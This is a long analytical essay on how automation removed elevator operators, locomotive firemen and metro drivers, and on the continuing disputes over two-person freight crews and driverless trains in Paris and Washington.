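Bellard's *Up, Please* quotes the Otis engineer Stephen Nichols, who dates automatic doors to 1948 and the first operatorless elevator to 1950, at the Atlantic Refining Building in Dallas. Houses had had operatorless elevators for half a century, so Nichols presumably means the first in a large office building. An office building in New Orleans got the same kind of system a few months later. Its machinery sent a car down from the top floor whenever another left the first floor (Southeastern Architectural Archive, 2011), which had been the starter's job. Nichols dates full automatic control and supervision to 1962, so engineers were apparently still developing it after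 the first towers had opened without operators.

### Whether operators were unnecessary for fifty years

Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950* gives a popular and much simpler version of this history. It repeats a claim from the broadcaster NPR that the automated elevator was invented in 1900 and that Americans took another five decades to become comfortable with it. If so, operators were unnecessary for those fifty years and kept their jobs only because the public was nervous.

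A small apartment house with light traffic could manage with push buttons instead of operators early in the century, and could manage well with the collective system of the mid-1920s. An Otis representative estimated in 1927 that running two elevators around the clock took four operators, who cost about $4,000 a year. Trade articles also promised owners an elevator that "never loafs in the hallways". An owner of such a building who kept operators after the collective system arrived was paying for other services, such as greeting residents and noticing strangers.

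The claim is mostly wrong for office towers, because their owners could not buy a machine that did the operator's whole job until about 1950. If an owner had dismissed his operators in 1930, passengers would have had to work the doors by hand, and nobody would have kept the cars evenly spaced.

Even then, an owner might reasonably have waited. The Empire State Building, which employed 100 operators for its 74 elevators, planned to start converting only in December 1963. Realtime 1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* reports that the building's management expected to spend $2 million on 58 automatic elevators, dismiss 65 operators and recover the money within five years. That implies a saving of roughly $6,000 a year for each operator dismissed, which is a good return but perhaps not enough to make an owner scrap working elevators. The delay in towers was therefore closer to ten or fifteen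 years than to fifty, and the cost of new equipment probably explains part of it. The popular claim fits small buildings better, but it is hard to say how many operators worked in them.

### The strike of 1945

On 24 September 1945, three weeks after the Second World War ended, workers in New York's commercial buildings went on strike over whether owners would accept contract terms recommended by a government panel. Freeman (2021), in *Working Class New York*, counts 15,000 strikers, including doormen, porters, firemen and maintenance workers as well as elevator operators. Newspapers at the time reported 11,000 strikers in 975 buildings on the first morning, and Papers Past's *COMMERCIAL LIFE PARALYSED* reports that the strike had reached about 2,000 buildings by the second day.

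More than 1.5 million people stayed away from work or milled around in the streets. Many could not or would not climb dozens of flights of stairs. But the quarter of a million garment workers who stayed out were also following what Freeman calls an unwritten law against crossing picket lines. Parziale (2021), in a thesis on the strike, strongly emphasizes this solidarity. Automatic elevators would not have brought all of them to work, so the size of the stoppage overstates how much the city depended on its operators.

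Freeman reports an estimate that the strike cost the economy $100 million, and says that federal tax collections fell by $8 million a day. Gizmodo's retelling describes the $100 million as lost taxes. At $8 million a day, tax losses would have taken more than twelve days to reach that amount, but Governor Thomas Dewey got both sides to accept an arbitrator after five. The arbitrator's terms favored the strikers.

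The dates don't fit well with Gizmodo's account of the strike as the moment when everything changed for the driverless elevator. Otis had applied for its patents on collective control twenty years before the strike, and automatic doors and group dispatching were still years away. The first large installation was in Dallas. New York, where the strike took place, still had about 35,000 operators in 1950. Owners also had other reasons to buy new elevators. *OTIS ELEVATOR COMPANY*, a company history, reports that postwar orders for new elevators and for the modernization of old ones rose 42% above the previous peak in 1929.

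Even so, the strike may well have hastened automation. Owners saw that operators could all stop work on the same day, which was a cost of employing them beyond their wages. If a strike on that scale came once in twenty years, the loss would average $5 million a year, or about $330 for each striker. But most of the loss would fall on tenants and their employees, and it would affect owners only if tenants began to prefer buildings without operators.

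Bellard quotes another writer's remark that the public refused to touch the controls during the strike, even after watching operators use them many times. This is weak evidence that people feared automatic elevators, because most of the idle cars needed a trained driver and it was sensible to stay away from the lever.

### Safety, crime and empty cars

Unions fought the new elevators mainly by arguing about safety. In 1953, manufacturers said that Chicago led the nation in fully automatic office elevators, and Martin Dwyer, president of the city's operators' union, appealed to tenants. Pessimists Archive's *Chicago Union Opens Drive Against Automatic Elevators*, a newspaper clipping from that year, reports that he told them their rents would not go down. He also said that operators could have prevented assaults, robberies and even murders in apartment houses, and that they carried badges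 and had certain police powers. Dwyer represented 4,000 operators and starters, so he had an interest in protecting their jobs. Still, better machinery could not answer his argument about crime, because a robber can use an elevator that works perfectly.

Some passengers were simply uneasy without an operator. Gray told NPR that people walked into a driverless elevator, looked around and walked straight back out to ask where the operator was. In the summer of 1954, the manufacturer Westinghouse introduced a recorded "Phantom Voice", which Elevator World's *Talking Elevators* describes as one of the systems designed to help passengers do without an operator.

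The fear of crime lasted longer. In 1963, according to Realtime 1960s, some young women in New York refused to board an empty car and waited until perhaps half a dozen people were inside. No police figures showed that crime had risen since automatic elevators became popular. Some newer buildings put television cameras in the cars and had the doorman watch the screens. One doorman said he had spotted a stranger that way and thrown him out. This kept a person monitoring the elevators at little extra cost, because one doorman, already in the lobby, could watch several cars.

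By then most of New York's operators had gone. The union president Thomas Shortman said that their number had fallen from 35,000 in 1950 to 10,000 in 1963, a drop of about 9% a year, and predicted that the job would disappear within another decade. His figures are round. He presumably knew how many members the union had lost, but he may have had to guess at the number of operators outside it.

Local 32B, the New York union that striking elevator operators founded in 1934, outlasted them. It had 42,801 members in 1976, according to the Reuther Library's *Local 32B Headquarters, 1954* (2008). Building workers' unions could also organise doormen and porters, so they could survive losing the operators, whereas some railway unions bargained for decades to keep particular jobs on trains.

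### One occupation out of 271

In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016), the economist James Bessen traced what had happened by 2010 to the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census. He found that many had disappeared, but only one, elevator operator, largely because of automation. Boardinghouse keepers disappeared because people stopped wanting boardinghouses, and telegraph operators because the telegraph became obsolete.

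Bessen distinguishes between automating most of a job and automating all of it. In the nineteenth century, machines automated 98% of the labor needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weavers rose because cloth became cheaper and people bought far more of it. If each yard needs only a fiftieth of the labor, employment holds steady when output grows fiftyfold. But when a machine needs no labor, extra demand doesn't bring the jobs back, so new elevators created no work for operators once their last task was automated.

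His count suggests that complete removal is rare, but it probably understates how often removal happens. A census occupation usually covers many tasks, so a person can stop checking a machine without losing her job. If a hospital no longer asked its technicians to repeat a measurement, the census would still count them as technicians. Elevator operators were unusual because their job was almost entirely running one machine. The comparison also ends in 2010, so it is weak evidence about newer machines that can do a wider range of tasks.

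### The attendants in New York's deep stations

Automation eliminated almost all elevator operators, but some old elevators still need one, such as a 1926 Otis in Minneapolis. Five subway stations in upper Manhattan also kept operators in their automatic elevators. The deepest of these stations is 180 feet underground, and most riders there depend on the elevators to reach the street.

When these elevators became automatic in the 1970s, the transit authority tried to eliminate the attendants, but local politicians persuaded the state to pass a law that kept them on the job, according to Surf Wiki's *181st Street station (IND Eighth Avenue Line)*. For years, each elevator ran only when it had an attendant. In January 2004 the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the subway, cut 22 positions, left one staffed elevator at each station and began running the others unattended.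 It expected to save $1.15 million a year, or about $52,000 a position. Riders also had more elevators available, because the unstaffed ones no longer sat idle.

The MTA tried to remove the remaining attendants in 2007 and 2018 but gave up both times after protests. Gothamist's *I Spent An Overnight Shift With One Of The Few Remaining Subway* (2019) follows one of them, Lisa Clark, through a night at the 191st Street station. She rode up and down about 750 times, playing jazz on her phone. Another employee, whose job was to check on the attendants, brought her coffee.

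The union says that the attendants make riders feel safe, call the police when something looks wrong and stop people from panicking. They are not guards, and Clark said she could not carry mace. One attendant calmed a claustrophobic passenger in a stuck car until firefighters got them both out through a hatch, and another called an ambulance for a man who had collapsed. These are real benefits, but an intercom or a camera might provide some of them, and nobody seems to have measured whether the attendants reduce crime. Passengers often wait for the elevator that has an attendant, according to Surf Wiki, and this is the best evidence that riders value them.

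The job also gives the MTA a place for workers who can't do physically demanding work. All the attendants are station cleaners whom the MTA has put on restricted duty for medical reasons, including Clark, who had arthritis. A union officer told Gothamist that no other job in the system would spare them physical strain.

By the end of 2021 the MTA had replaced nearly all the elevators at the five stations. In June 2023 it announced that the new security and communications equipment allowed it to move the attendants to cleaning jobs (Elevator World, *NYC MTA Plans To Reassign Elevator Operators at Deep Manhattan Stations*, 2023). The union and several elected officials sued, and in August a judge, Machelle Sweeting, ordered the MTA to keep the attendants unless it first held public hearings. Passengers can run the elevators by pressing a button, but Sweeting reasoned that removing the attendants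 amounted to closing a means of access to the station (Elevator World, *Judge Keeps NY Elevator Operators in Place With Order*, 2023).

TWU Local 100 (2023), the attendants' union, considered the ruling a win, though the MTA could try again after holding hearings. The judge did not decide whether the cut would violate the city's human rights law by taking help away from disabled riders. Surf Wiki's account of the 181st Street station, which dates from December 2025 or later, still describes attendants working there.

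Out-of-service elevators have been a bigger problem for disabled riders. In July 2026 the MTA settled a lawsuit by disability advocates over broken subway elevators. Khalifeh (2026), in *MTA settles suit to make subway elevators more reliable*, reports that the elevators now work 95% to 98% of the time and that the settlement commits the MTA to staying above 95%. An elevator that works 95% of the time is out of service for an average of 72 minutes a day, and an attendant cannot get it running again.

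## Locomotive firemen and two-person freight crews

Elevator operators kept their jobs until machines could do all of the work, but locomotive firemen stayed in the cab for decades after diesel engines replaced steam and eliminated their main task.

The fireman on a steam locomotive made the steam by shovelling coal into the firebox or, on later engines, controlling a mechanical stoker or an oil burner. He also kept enough water in the boiler to cover the top of the firebox, because the boiler could explode if the water fell too low. Agnew (1952) notes in *The Diesel-Electric Locomotive and the Railway Employees* that a steam locomotive could boil off more than 70,000 pounds of water an hour. When the fireman could leave the fire, he kept a lookout from the left side of the cab, because the long boiler blocked the engineer's view on that side.

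A diesel locomotive burns its fuel inside an engine, which turns a generator that powers the electric motors driving the wheels. It has no fire to feed, although some passenger diesels carried a small boiler to heat the cars. By Agnew's figures, a diesel turned about 30% of the energy in its fuel into motion, compared with 7% for an ordinary modern steam engine. American railroads began using diesels in switching yards in 1924, on passenger trains in 1934 and on freight trains in 1941.

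### How firemen came to ride on diesels

Some of the first diesel passenger trains covered long distances with only an engineer in the cab. According to Horowitz's *The Diesel Firemen Issue on the Railroads*, this began to change in 1935, when the Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen threatened to strike against the Chicago, Burlington & Quincy Railroad. The railroad agreed to put a fireman on its diesel streamliners, and many other railroads made similar agreements. In February 1937 a national agreement required a fireman on main-line passenger diesels and on any diesel with more than 90,000 pounds on its driving wheels, a threshold most diesels already exceeded.

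The railroads expected the agreement to cost them about $445,000 a year, while the union expected it to create some 700 jobs. These estimates are inconsistent, since together they imply a wage of only $636 a year. But the cost was certainly small, because nearly all trains still ran on steam. It grew as the railroads replaced steam engines with diesels, and another national agreement kept the requirement in 1950. By 1958 there were about 32,000 firemen on freight and yard diesels, and they earned just over $200 million a year, about 450 times the railroads' original estimate.

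In the 1940s the engineers' and firemen's unions also each demanded an additional crew member from its own ranks on multi-unit diesels. Presidential emergency boards, which investigate disputes that threaten a rail strike, rejected these demands twice. The second board reported in 1949 that an extra fireman in the engine room could do little about the rare explosions there. It also found no valid safety reason for keeping a fireman in the cab of every road diesel at all times. Neither decision removed the fireman whom the 1937 agreement had put in the cab.

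### The Canadian settlement

In 1956 the Canadian Pacific Railway proposed to stop using firemen on freight and yard diesels. The firemen went on strike briefly in January 1957 and returned to work when both sides agreed to a Royal Commission chaired by R. L. Kellock.

A Canadian freight train then had a crew of five. The conductor and one trainman rode in the caboose at the back, while the engineer, the fireman and another trainman rode in the cab. The union argued that the fireman passed on hand signals, kept a lookout, helped with mechanical trouble and could take over from an engineer who fell ill.

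According to Horowitz, the commission found another way to do each of these jobs. Crews on the ground could signal directly to the engineer or use a radio. The trainman in the cab already sat on the left and looked out. The railway had moved repairs to its shops and gave engine crews no tools. If the engineer collapsed, the trainman could stop the train with the emergency brake valve, or a dead-man control could stop it when the engineer let go. Some Canadian lines already ran without firemen, including one 357 miles long that served Labrador's iron mines.

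The argument about lookouts is the most relevant to later disputes. If each person in a cab misses one hazard in ten, independently of the others, then out of 1,000 hazards one person misses 100, two miss 10 and three miss one. The second person catches 90 more hazards, and the third catches only nine more. Real lookouts do worse, because fog blocks the view for all of them and they may rely on each other to watch. The commission was judging the need for a third person in the cab, and its answers partly depended on there being a second, so they provide little support for running a train with one.

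The commission reported in December 1957 that freight and yard diesels did not need firemen. The union rejected the report and struck again in May 1958, but the other railway unions gave it too little support to stop the trains, and it gave up after three days. The following year it called off a strike against Canadian National, the other large railway, and accepted the same principle there.

### Removing the American firemen

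American railroads had made a similar proposal in 1956 but withdrew it as part of a three-year agreement. On 2 November 1959, two days after that agreement's ban on rule changes expired, they gave notice that they wanted to decide when to use a fireman on freight and yard diesels. They also wanted to change other work rules, and said the rules together wasted more than $500 million a year. Horowitz, writing in 1960, thought the firemen had little chance of winning, partly because their union needed help from the engineers' union, with which it competed for members.

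A presidential commission with members from the railroads, the unions and the public held 96 days of hearings. In February 1962 its public members recommended phasing out most firemen, but the unions rejected the recommendation. In April 1963 President Kennedy appointed another emergency board to prevent a national strike.

Emergency Board No. 154's *Report to the President by the Emergency Board* (1963) describes a narrower dispute than the railroads' talk of waste suggested. The railroads accepted that somebody had to keep a lookout on the left, pass on signals and deal with faults, but thought the other two people in the cab could do it. The firemen had hinted that some daylight jobs in yards and on branch lines could be cut. The fireman's role was vestigial in that the diesel had made his original task unnecessary, but he still did some useful work that others could also do.

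The board proposed letting railroads leave a fireman's job empty whenever it became vacant. If the union objected, it would have to show that this endangered safety or overburdened the rest of the crew. A neutral referee would decide within 15 days of receiving the case, and the job would stay empty until then. This would have turned a general argument about safety into a series of arguments about particular trains.

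The two sides still failed to agree. On 28 August 1963, hours before a strike was due to begin, Kennedy signed a law that sent the dispute to a board of seven arbitrators. Time called this the first peacetime arbitration that Congress had imposed. In November the board issued Award 282, which found that almost all of the 33,000 firemen on freight and yard diesels were "not necessary" and that the railroads should phase them out. Local union officials could choose up to 10% of the jobs to keep, which let them protect the places where they thought a fireman mattered most.

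The award and the Canadian settlement both relied heavily on **attrition**, which means leaving a job empty when its holder retires, resigns, dies or is promoted. Firemen received different terms depending on how long they had worked.

| Service | Canadian Pacific, 1958 | United States, Award 282 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest | Hired before April 1953: kept his job until he left or won promotion | Ten years or more: kept his job until he left or won promotion |
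| Middle | Hired from April 1953 to March 1956: moved to work as a trainman or yardman, with pay if no such work was available | Two to ten years: kept his job until the railroad offered a comparable one, with his earnings protected for up to five years |
| Shortest | Hired from April 1956: lost his job but had preference over new applicants | Under two years: lost his job and received severance pay |

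The reason for the Canadian dates was that the railway had told the union about its plan by April 1956, so anyone who joined later knew that the job might not last. Emergency Board No. 154 had suggested the same principle. It also wanted the railroads to pay for retraining, because the railroads had benefited from the diesel and the firemen had no control over its arrival.

Attrition is an expensive way to remove a job. If a tenth of the remaining firemen left each year, the railroads would pay the equivalent of ten more years' wages for the whole group, or about $2 billion at 1958 rates. The actual cost was presumably lower, because the railroads could dismiss the newest firemen and move others to jobs they needed to fill anyway. But attrition gave the men with the most to lose less reason to fight the cuts.

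When the award expired in 1966, the union claimed that the old rules were back in force and struck several railroads. Federal courts in Washington decided that the expiry did not automatically restore the jobs and that the two sides would have to negotiate any change. Some states also required a fireman by law, and in 1968 the Supreme Court let Arkansas keep its requirement.

A national agreement in 1972 ended the general requirement for firemen on freight and yard diesels, and kept the position mainly to train engineers. In 1985 the railroads and the United Transportation Union, which the firemen's union had helped to form, undid the 1937 agreement after 48 years by agreeing to stop hiring firemen. Firemen already working kept their rights, and future engineers would come from among conductors and trainmen.

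### What the conductor does now

Railroads continued to cut the typical freight crew, from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, according to a federal appeals court's decision on crew size, *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (11th Cir. 2026). The two are an engineer, who drives the train, and a conductor, who is in charge of the crew, keeps track of the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns. Unlike conductors on New York's subway, freight conductors have no doors to operate.

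The conductor also used to be the main safeguard against an engineer who missed a signal. **Positive train control** (PTC) now provides much of that protection. Congress required it on many main lines in 2008, after a commuter train near Los Angeles passed a red signal and 25 people died, and the railroads finished installing it in 2020. A computer on the locomotive compares the train's position with a map of the track. It receives signals, speed limits and the locations of work crews by radio, and calculates the distance the train needs to stop. If the engineer is about to go too far or too fast, the computer warns him, and if he doesn't respond, it applies the brakes.

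Positive train control (PTC) is a machine that automatically checks a person. It is designed to prevent collisions between trains, derailments from excessive speed, entry into work zones and movement through switches in the wrong position. It does not detect a child on the track, set a hand brake or inspect a damaged car. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railroad safety, has listed eight of the conductor's safety functions that PTC does not perform.

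### Two opposite decisions on the same question

The modern argument over the second person began with a disaster at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in July 2013. An engineer working alone parked a train of crude oil on a slope above the town, set too few hand brakes and left for the night. The train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. That December another oil train hit a derailed grain train near Casselton, North Dakota, and crew members helped keep the fire from spreading. In 2016 the FRA proposed requiring two people on most trains.

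Three years later, the Federal Railroad Administration withdrew the proposal in *Train Crew Staffing* (2019), citing the Canadian investigators' finding that one person could have set enough hand brakes at Lac-Mégantic in a reasonable time. The investigators could not conclude that crew size had contributed to the accident, but they did not rule it out. A second person might have noticed that the engineer hadn't tested the brakes properly, though the investigators thought a larger crew at a railroad with such a poor safety culture might have done no better.

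The agency had reviewed seventeen years of accident reports and found no accident with a lone crew member that a second person would clearly have prevented. But it didn't know how many miles one-person trains had run, so it couldn't compare their accident rate with that of other trains. A risk assessment submitted by the railroads' trade association found almost no difference between one-person and two-person crews where PTC was fully working. The agency also worried that a rule would hold back automation, which might prevent accidents caused by human error.

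In *FRA just reduced the prospects of a safer railroad industry*, Previsich and Pierce (2019), the presidents of the two main rail unions, accused the agency of ignoring its own research on what crews do. In 2021 a federal appeals court threw out the withdrawal, mainly because the agency had also tried to use it to override state laws on crew size.

The Federal Railroad Administration then reversed its position in *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024), which made two people the default on freight trains. The agency cited longer freight trains, some nearly three miles long, and a 41% rise in the rate of accidents caused by human factors, from 0.95 per million train-miles in 2013 to 1.34 in 2022. It also argued that a lone crew member could not leave the cab to secure the train with hand brakes without breaking other safety rules.

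The accident figures are poor evidence for the rule. The large railroads run all their main-line trains with at least two people, so most of these accidents presumably happened to trains with full crews. The figures may show that railroads became worse at preventing mistakes, but not that a second person prevents them.

The derailment at East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023 is similarly weak evidence for the two-person crew rule. Reuters discusses the rule in the context of the scrutiny that followed, but the FRA had proposed it about six months before the derailment. The train carried an engineer, a conductor and a trainee. A wheel bearing overheated, a trackside detector raised an alarm, and the train derailed while the engineer was stopping it. Afterwards the crew uncoupled the locomotives and drove them clear of the fire. A larger crew can help after such an accident, but nobody in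 the cab could have seen the bearing failing.

Better evidence comes from people who worked on trains. A former engineer testified that a young child on the track ignored his horn and bell, and that the conductor saved the child by running out onto the nose of the locomotive. Mike Rankin, a conductor, told an earlier hearing that he had separated his train after a collision at a crossing so that an ambulance could reach an injured teenager. These accounts show that a second person sometimes saves a life, but not how often. The agency received about 13,500 comments on its second proposal, and more than 98.5% of them supported it. The comments are a poor guide to the proposal's merits, because people whose jobs are at stake have more reason to write than people who pay slightly more for freight.

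### What it would take to settle the matter

The lack of accidents that a second person would have prevented is weak evidence too. Suppose lone engineers have 10% more accidents caused by human error. At the 2022 accident rate, researchers would need about 600 million train-miles with one-person crews to have a good chance of detecting the difference. That is roughly as far as all American trains travel in a year, and very few of them have one-person crews.

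The cost is easier to estimate. Suppose a conductor costs $120,000 a year and rides 30,000 miles, or $4 a mile. If lone engineers had twice as many accidents from human error, keeping the conductor would cost about $3 million for each accident prevented. If they had 10% more, it would cost about $30 million. Many of these accidents are minor derailments that do far less damage than that.

The case for a second person therefore depends largely on disasters and on the conductor's other work. At $4 a mile, conductors on every train would cost about $2.4 billion a year. If preventing disasters were their only benefit, they would have to prevent more than two $1 billion disasters a year to justify that cost. But railroads that removed their conductors would still have to pay somebody to repair couplings, move cars and clear blocked crossings, so they would save much less than $2.4 billion.

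Railroads have proposed conductors who work from trucks and drive to any train that needs help. This resembles exception review. It would work better for a broken coupling than for an emergency such as a child on the track, because help might take half an hour to arrive.

### The rule in court

The 2024 rule allows some one-person trains. Smaller railroads may continue one-person operations they established at least two years before the rule took effect, and may start new ones that carry no dangerous cargo, provided they tell the FRA and take certain precautions. One precaution is an alerter, a device that sounds an alarm if the engineer is inactive for too long and then stops the train. The largest railroads need special approval and must show that one person would be at least as safe as two. Lassen (2024) reports in *FRA issues rule requiring two-person train crews (updated)* that the railroads'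 trade association called the rule "unfounded and unnecessary".

Six railroads and two trade groups challenged the rule in court, and on 11 August 2026 the Eleventh Circuit upheld it by two votes to one. Judge Robin Rosenbaum wrote for the majority that a safety agency may act on research, testimony and reasonable predictions without waiting for statistics. Serious rail accidents are rare, so an agency that needed statistical certainty would have to wait for enough of them to happen.

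Judge Elizabeth Branch dissented, arguing that the agency had relied on largely the same research in 2019 and 2024 but drawn opposite conclusions without ever properly explaining why. The evidence that trains had grown longer, for example, came from a study that ended in 2017.

She also objected that the agency had left labor out of its estimate that the rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years, mostly for paperwork and equipment. At the wage assumed above, that would pay for fewer than ten conductors. An earlier estimate, for the 2016 proposal, included labor and came to as much as $27.7 million. The majority replied that second crew members accounted for only about $2 million of the earlier figure after exceptions, so leaving them out could not explain most of the drop. It also noted that railroads could avoid the labor cost by getting approval for one-person crews.

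Branch has the better economic argument. Apart from requirements such as alerters, the rule can prevent accidents only by keeping a second person on trains that would otherwise have lost one, and that person must be paid. The agency's lawyer told the court that the agency expected two-person crews to remain the norm. The majority may still be right on the law, since the statute does not require the agency to weigh costs against benefits.

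The railroad groups asked the full court in September to rehear the case, arguing that the decision expands the agency's power and conflicts with Supreme Court precedent (Curley, 2026). The rule has been in effect since June 2024.

### Trains with nobody aboard

In Western Australia, the mining company Rio Tinto runs iron ore trains about 2.4 kilometres long without anyone in the cab. The first loaded one reached port in July 2018, and by the end of that year the company was using the system across its network in the Pilbara, a hot, thinly populated region. Computers control the throttle and brakes, while staff in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away, watch the trains and can intervene. On American freight trains, an engineer in the cab still takes part in controlling the train.

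Removing the driver also eliminated the stops to change drivers and the long road journeys that took drivers to and from their trains. An American railroad that removed only the conductor would still have to stop trains to change engineers and take engineers to and from their trains by road.

In May 2024 one of the system's trains ran into wagons standing on the track, and several of its own wagons derailed. Nobody was hurt. A driver might not have prevented the collision, because a loaded ore train can take more than a kilometre to stop. He would also have been in the leading locomotive when it hit the wagons.

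In Australia, Rio Tinto owns the mines, the tracks and the trains, and moves one kind of cargo on a few routes. American freight trains carry chlorine and crude oil through towns, share tracks with other companies' trains and stop to drop off and collect cars along the way. The Australian trains are therefore good evidence that a computer can drive a heavy train, but they are less useful for judging who would set the hand brakes, or clear a crossing for an ambulance, on an American railroad.

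## Drivers and conductors on automated metros

A metro is easier to automate than a freight railroad because its trains have the track to themselves, stop at the same stations all day and never drop off cars at sidings. In 1968, London opened a line whose trains drive themselves. Nearly sixty years later, most of the world's metro trains still carry a driver, and most of New York's also carry a conductor.

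### What the person does at each grade

Automatic metros combine two systems that people often confuse. **Automatic train protection** tracks every train's position and stops any train that gets too close to another or goes too fast, much as positive train control does on freight lines. **Automatic train operation** drives the train, accelerating, braking and stopping at platforms within the limits that the protection system sets.

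An international standard ranks lines in **grades of automation**, according to how much of the crew's work machines do. At grade 0, which applies mostly to trams, the driver keeps a safe distance by looking ahead.

| Grade | Driving | Doors and departure | Watching the track | Breakdowns and evacuation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Driver, under automatic protection | Driver or conductor | Driver | Crew on board | Washington, 2009 to 2024 |
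| 2 | Machine | Driver or conductor | Driver | Crew on board | Victoria line, London |
| 3 | Machine | Attendant or machine | Barriers or sensors | Attendant on board | Docklands Light Railway, London |
| 4 | Machine | Machine | Barriers or sensors | Control room, then staff who travel to the train | Paris Line 1, Honolulu |

At Grade 2, the driver is on the loop while the train is moving and in the loop when it leaves a station. On the Victoria line, the driver closes the doors and presses two buttons together, and the train takes itself to the next stop. If the automatic driving fails, the driver takes over by hand. The line has never had guards, whereas other Underground lines kept them to work the doors, the last of them until 2000. London therefore used automation to do without a guard, but it has kept the driver, even when it replaced all the line's trains and signals around 2011.

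The driver of an automated train does little of the driving, but still works the doors, watches the track and looks after the passengers if the train breaks down. Watching the track has limited value, because a train that enters a station at 60 kilometres an hour needs about 140 metres to stop, including a second or two for the driver to react. If somebody falls from the platform closer than that, the driver can brake but can't avoid hitting them.

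Platform doors work better because they keep almost everyone off the track. They are set in a barrier along the platform edge and open only when a train has stopped behind them. Cities usually install them before removing drivers, but they aren't strictly necessary. Vancouver has run driverless trains past open platforms since the 1980s, using sensors that stop the trains when something falls onto the track.

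Breakdowns are the hardest part to automate. At Grade 4, control room staff can watch the passengers on cameras, talk to them and sometimes restart the train remotely. But if passengers have to get out in a tunnel, somebody must travel to the train to help them, or they must manage alone.

### Converting Paris Line 1

Most unattended lines opened without drivers, but Paris Line 1 opened with them in 1900. Its operator, RATP, converted it between 2007 and 2012 while keeping it in service. RATP strengthened the platform edges and installed platform doors at all 25 stations, working mostly at night. It also bought a new fleet, built a control room and replaced the signals. From November 2011, trains with and without drivers shared the line for more than a year, so the new equipment had to control both. RATP had negotiated with the unions in advance, and it moved the line's drivers to other lines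 or into supervisory jobs.

The conversion lets RATP add trains at short notice without finding crews. It also limits how much a strike can disrupt service. When workers struck over pensions in winter 2019–20, most of the Metro shut down, but the driverless Lines 1 and 14 kept running. New York's elevator operators had shown in 1945 how much bargaining power workers get from being able to stop a machine that everyone needs. Managers and unions therefore both have reasons unrelated to safety to care whether a train keeps its last staff member.

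### Two crashes in Washington

Washington's Metro subway opened in March 1976 with five Red Line stops (Ryan, 2026, *Metro board to vote on plan to fully automate Red Line*). Its trains drove themselves from the start, with an operator in the cab who worked the doors and could take over.

By the 1990s, the Washington Metro's managers trusted automatic driving too much. They required it at all times and in all weather. During a snowstorm in January 1996, a train in automatic mode slid past the platform at Shady Grove, at the end of the Red Line, and hit a parked train, killing the operator. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates such accidents, faulted managers for imposing the rule without understanding the system's limits and for leaving employees no room to use their judgement. The operator could presumably tell that the rails were slippery,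 but he had no authority to drive by hand, so he was a check in name only.

A crash on 22 June 2009 ended automatic driving. A Red Line train ran into a stopped train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people, including the operator of the moving train.

Metro's protection system located trains by sending an electrical signal through each section of track. When a train's wheels blocked the signal, the system treated the section as occupied. At Fort Totten, faulty equipment produced a stray signal that looked like the normal one, so the system treated the section as empty while a train was standing in it. It cleared the following train to run at full speed, and the automatic controls drove it at that speed. The operator hit the emergency brake when she saw the stopped train, but it was too late to prevent a collision.

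According to KSL's *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human*, the NTSB blamed a maintenance problem in the signalling that keeps trains apart. Metro had developed a better test for this kind of fault after two near-collisions in 2005, but it hadn't made sure technicians across the system used it. The track equipment also set off so many alarms that employees had stopped taking them seriously.

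### Fifteen years of manual driving

Metro responded by having operators drive every train by hand for fifteen years, although the automatic driving system had worked. Randy Clarke, Metro's chief executive, told the Associated Press, in a report carried by KSL, that automatic driving had nothing to do with what went wrong at Fort Totten.

An operator who drives by hand gets her speed limits from the same track equipment, so the same fault would also falsely indicate to her that the way was clear. She might brake a little sooner than someone watching a machine, because she is already looking ahead with her hand on the controls and doesn't first have to notice that the machine is wrong. But on a curve or in a dark tunnel, she might still see the stopped train too late. Another such crash became less likely mainly because the suspect equipment was replaced and the rest was tested.

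Manual driving was a sensible precaution as long as Metro didn't know how many other sections had the same fault. It is harder to see what danger it was still protecting passengers from by the end. Clarke said that the crash "paralyzed" Metro's plans for further automation, and in the same report an urban planning professor at Arizona State University said that a public system has to be perfect to keep the public's trust. Metro probably also delayed because another crash in automatic mode would have ended careers, while few passengers would have thanked it for the slightly smoother and more regular trains that automatic driving offers.

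### The return of automatic driving

Metro resumed automatic driving on the Red Line on 15 December 2024. *Even more automation could be coming to Metro* (Lukert, 2025) reports that by the beginning of April 2025, Red Line trains had overrun stations about 220 times, compared with 144 times on the whole system in all of 2023. That is about two overruns a day on one line, compared with one every two and a half days on all six lines when people were driving.

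The machine was therefore much worse than Metro's operators at stopping in the right place, though it still stopped correctly nearly every time. If Red Line trains make about 10,000 station stops a day, it missed about one in 5,000.

An overrun leaves the front doors beyond the end of the platform. An operator in the cab can keep them shut, so an overrun usually causes a delay. The 1996 overrun at Shady Grove was fatal, but the rails were icy and another train was parked beyond the platform. The overruns are also weak evidence about the risk of another collision like the one at Fort Totten, because separate systems handle stopping at platforms and detecting other trains.

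The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission, which oversees Metro, advised it to postpone its plans for automatic driving because of the overruns. Metro went ahead anyway, extending automatic driving to the Green and Yellow lines (Bonk, 2025, *Metro takes next steps toward full automation of rail system*) and to the remaining lines later that year. This seems a defensible risk with an operator in every cab, but the same overrun rate would be a better reason to delay removing the operators.

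Operators now drive by hand in bad weather and around track work, which reverses the rule that contributed to the death at Shady Grove. Clarke told Bonk that Metro also switches to manual driving during special events and at certain times of day, so that operators stay "very sharp on their skill set". Bainbridge recommended similar practice for chemical plants. Manual driving costs Metro very little because a trained operator is already in the cab. Nobody seems to have worked out how many hours of practice are enough.

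### The $913 million plan

In April 2026 Metro's board approved $913 million to prepare the Red Line for full automation. Streetsblog USA reports that the money will pay for platform doors at all 27 stations and for communications-based train control (CBTC) equipment in three rail yards and on the trains. With CBTC, trains report their positions by radio, so the signalling depends much less on the sort of track equipment that failed at Fort Totten. Metro expects to install everything between 2030 and 2034. KSL reports that 2033 is the earliest year trains might run with nobody in the cab.

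The platform doors will probably account for most of the cost. Metro had estimated that automating the whole system would cost about $5.6 billion, including $2.1 billion for doors at its 98 stations. That is about $21 million a station, or $580 million for the Red Line. The doors will be 5 feet 7 inches tall, so a determined person could still climb over them. But they should prevent nearly all accidental falls, which an operator in the cab can rarely stop.

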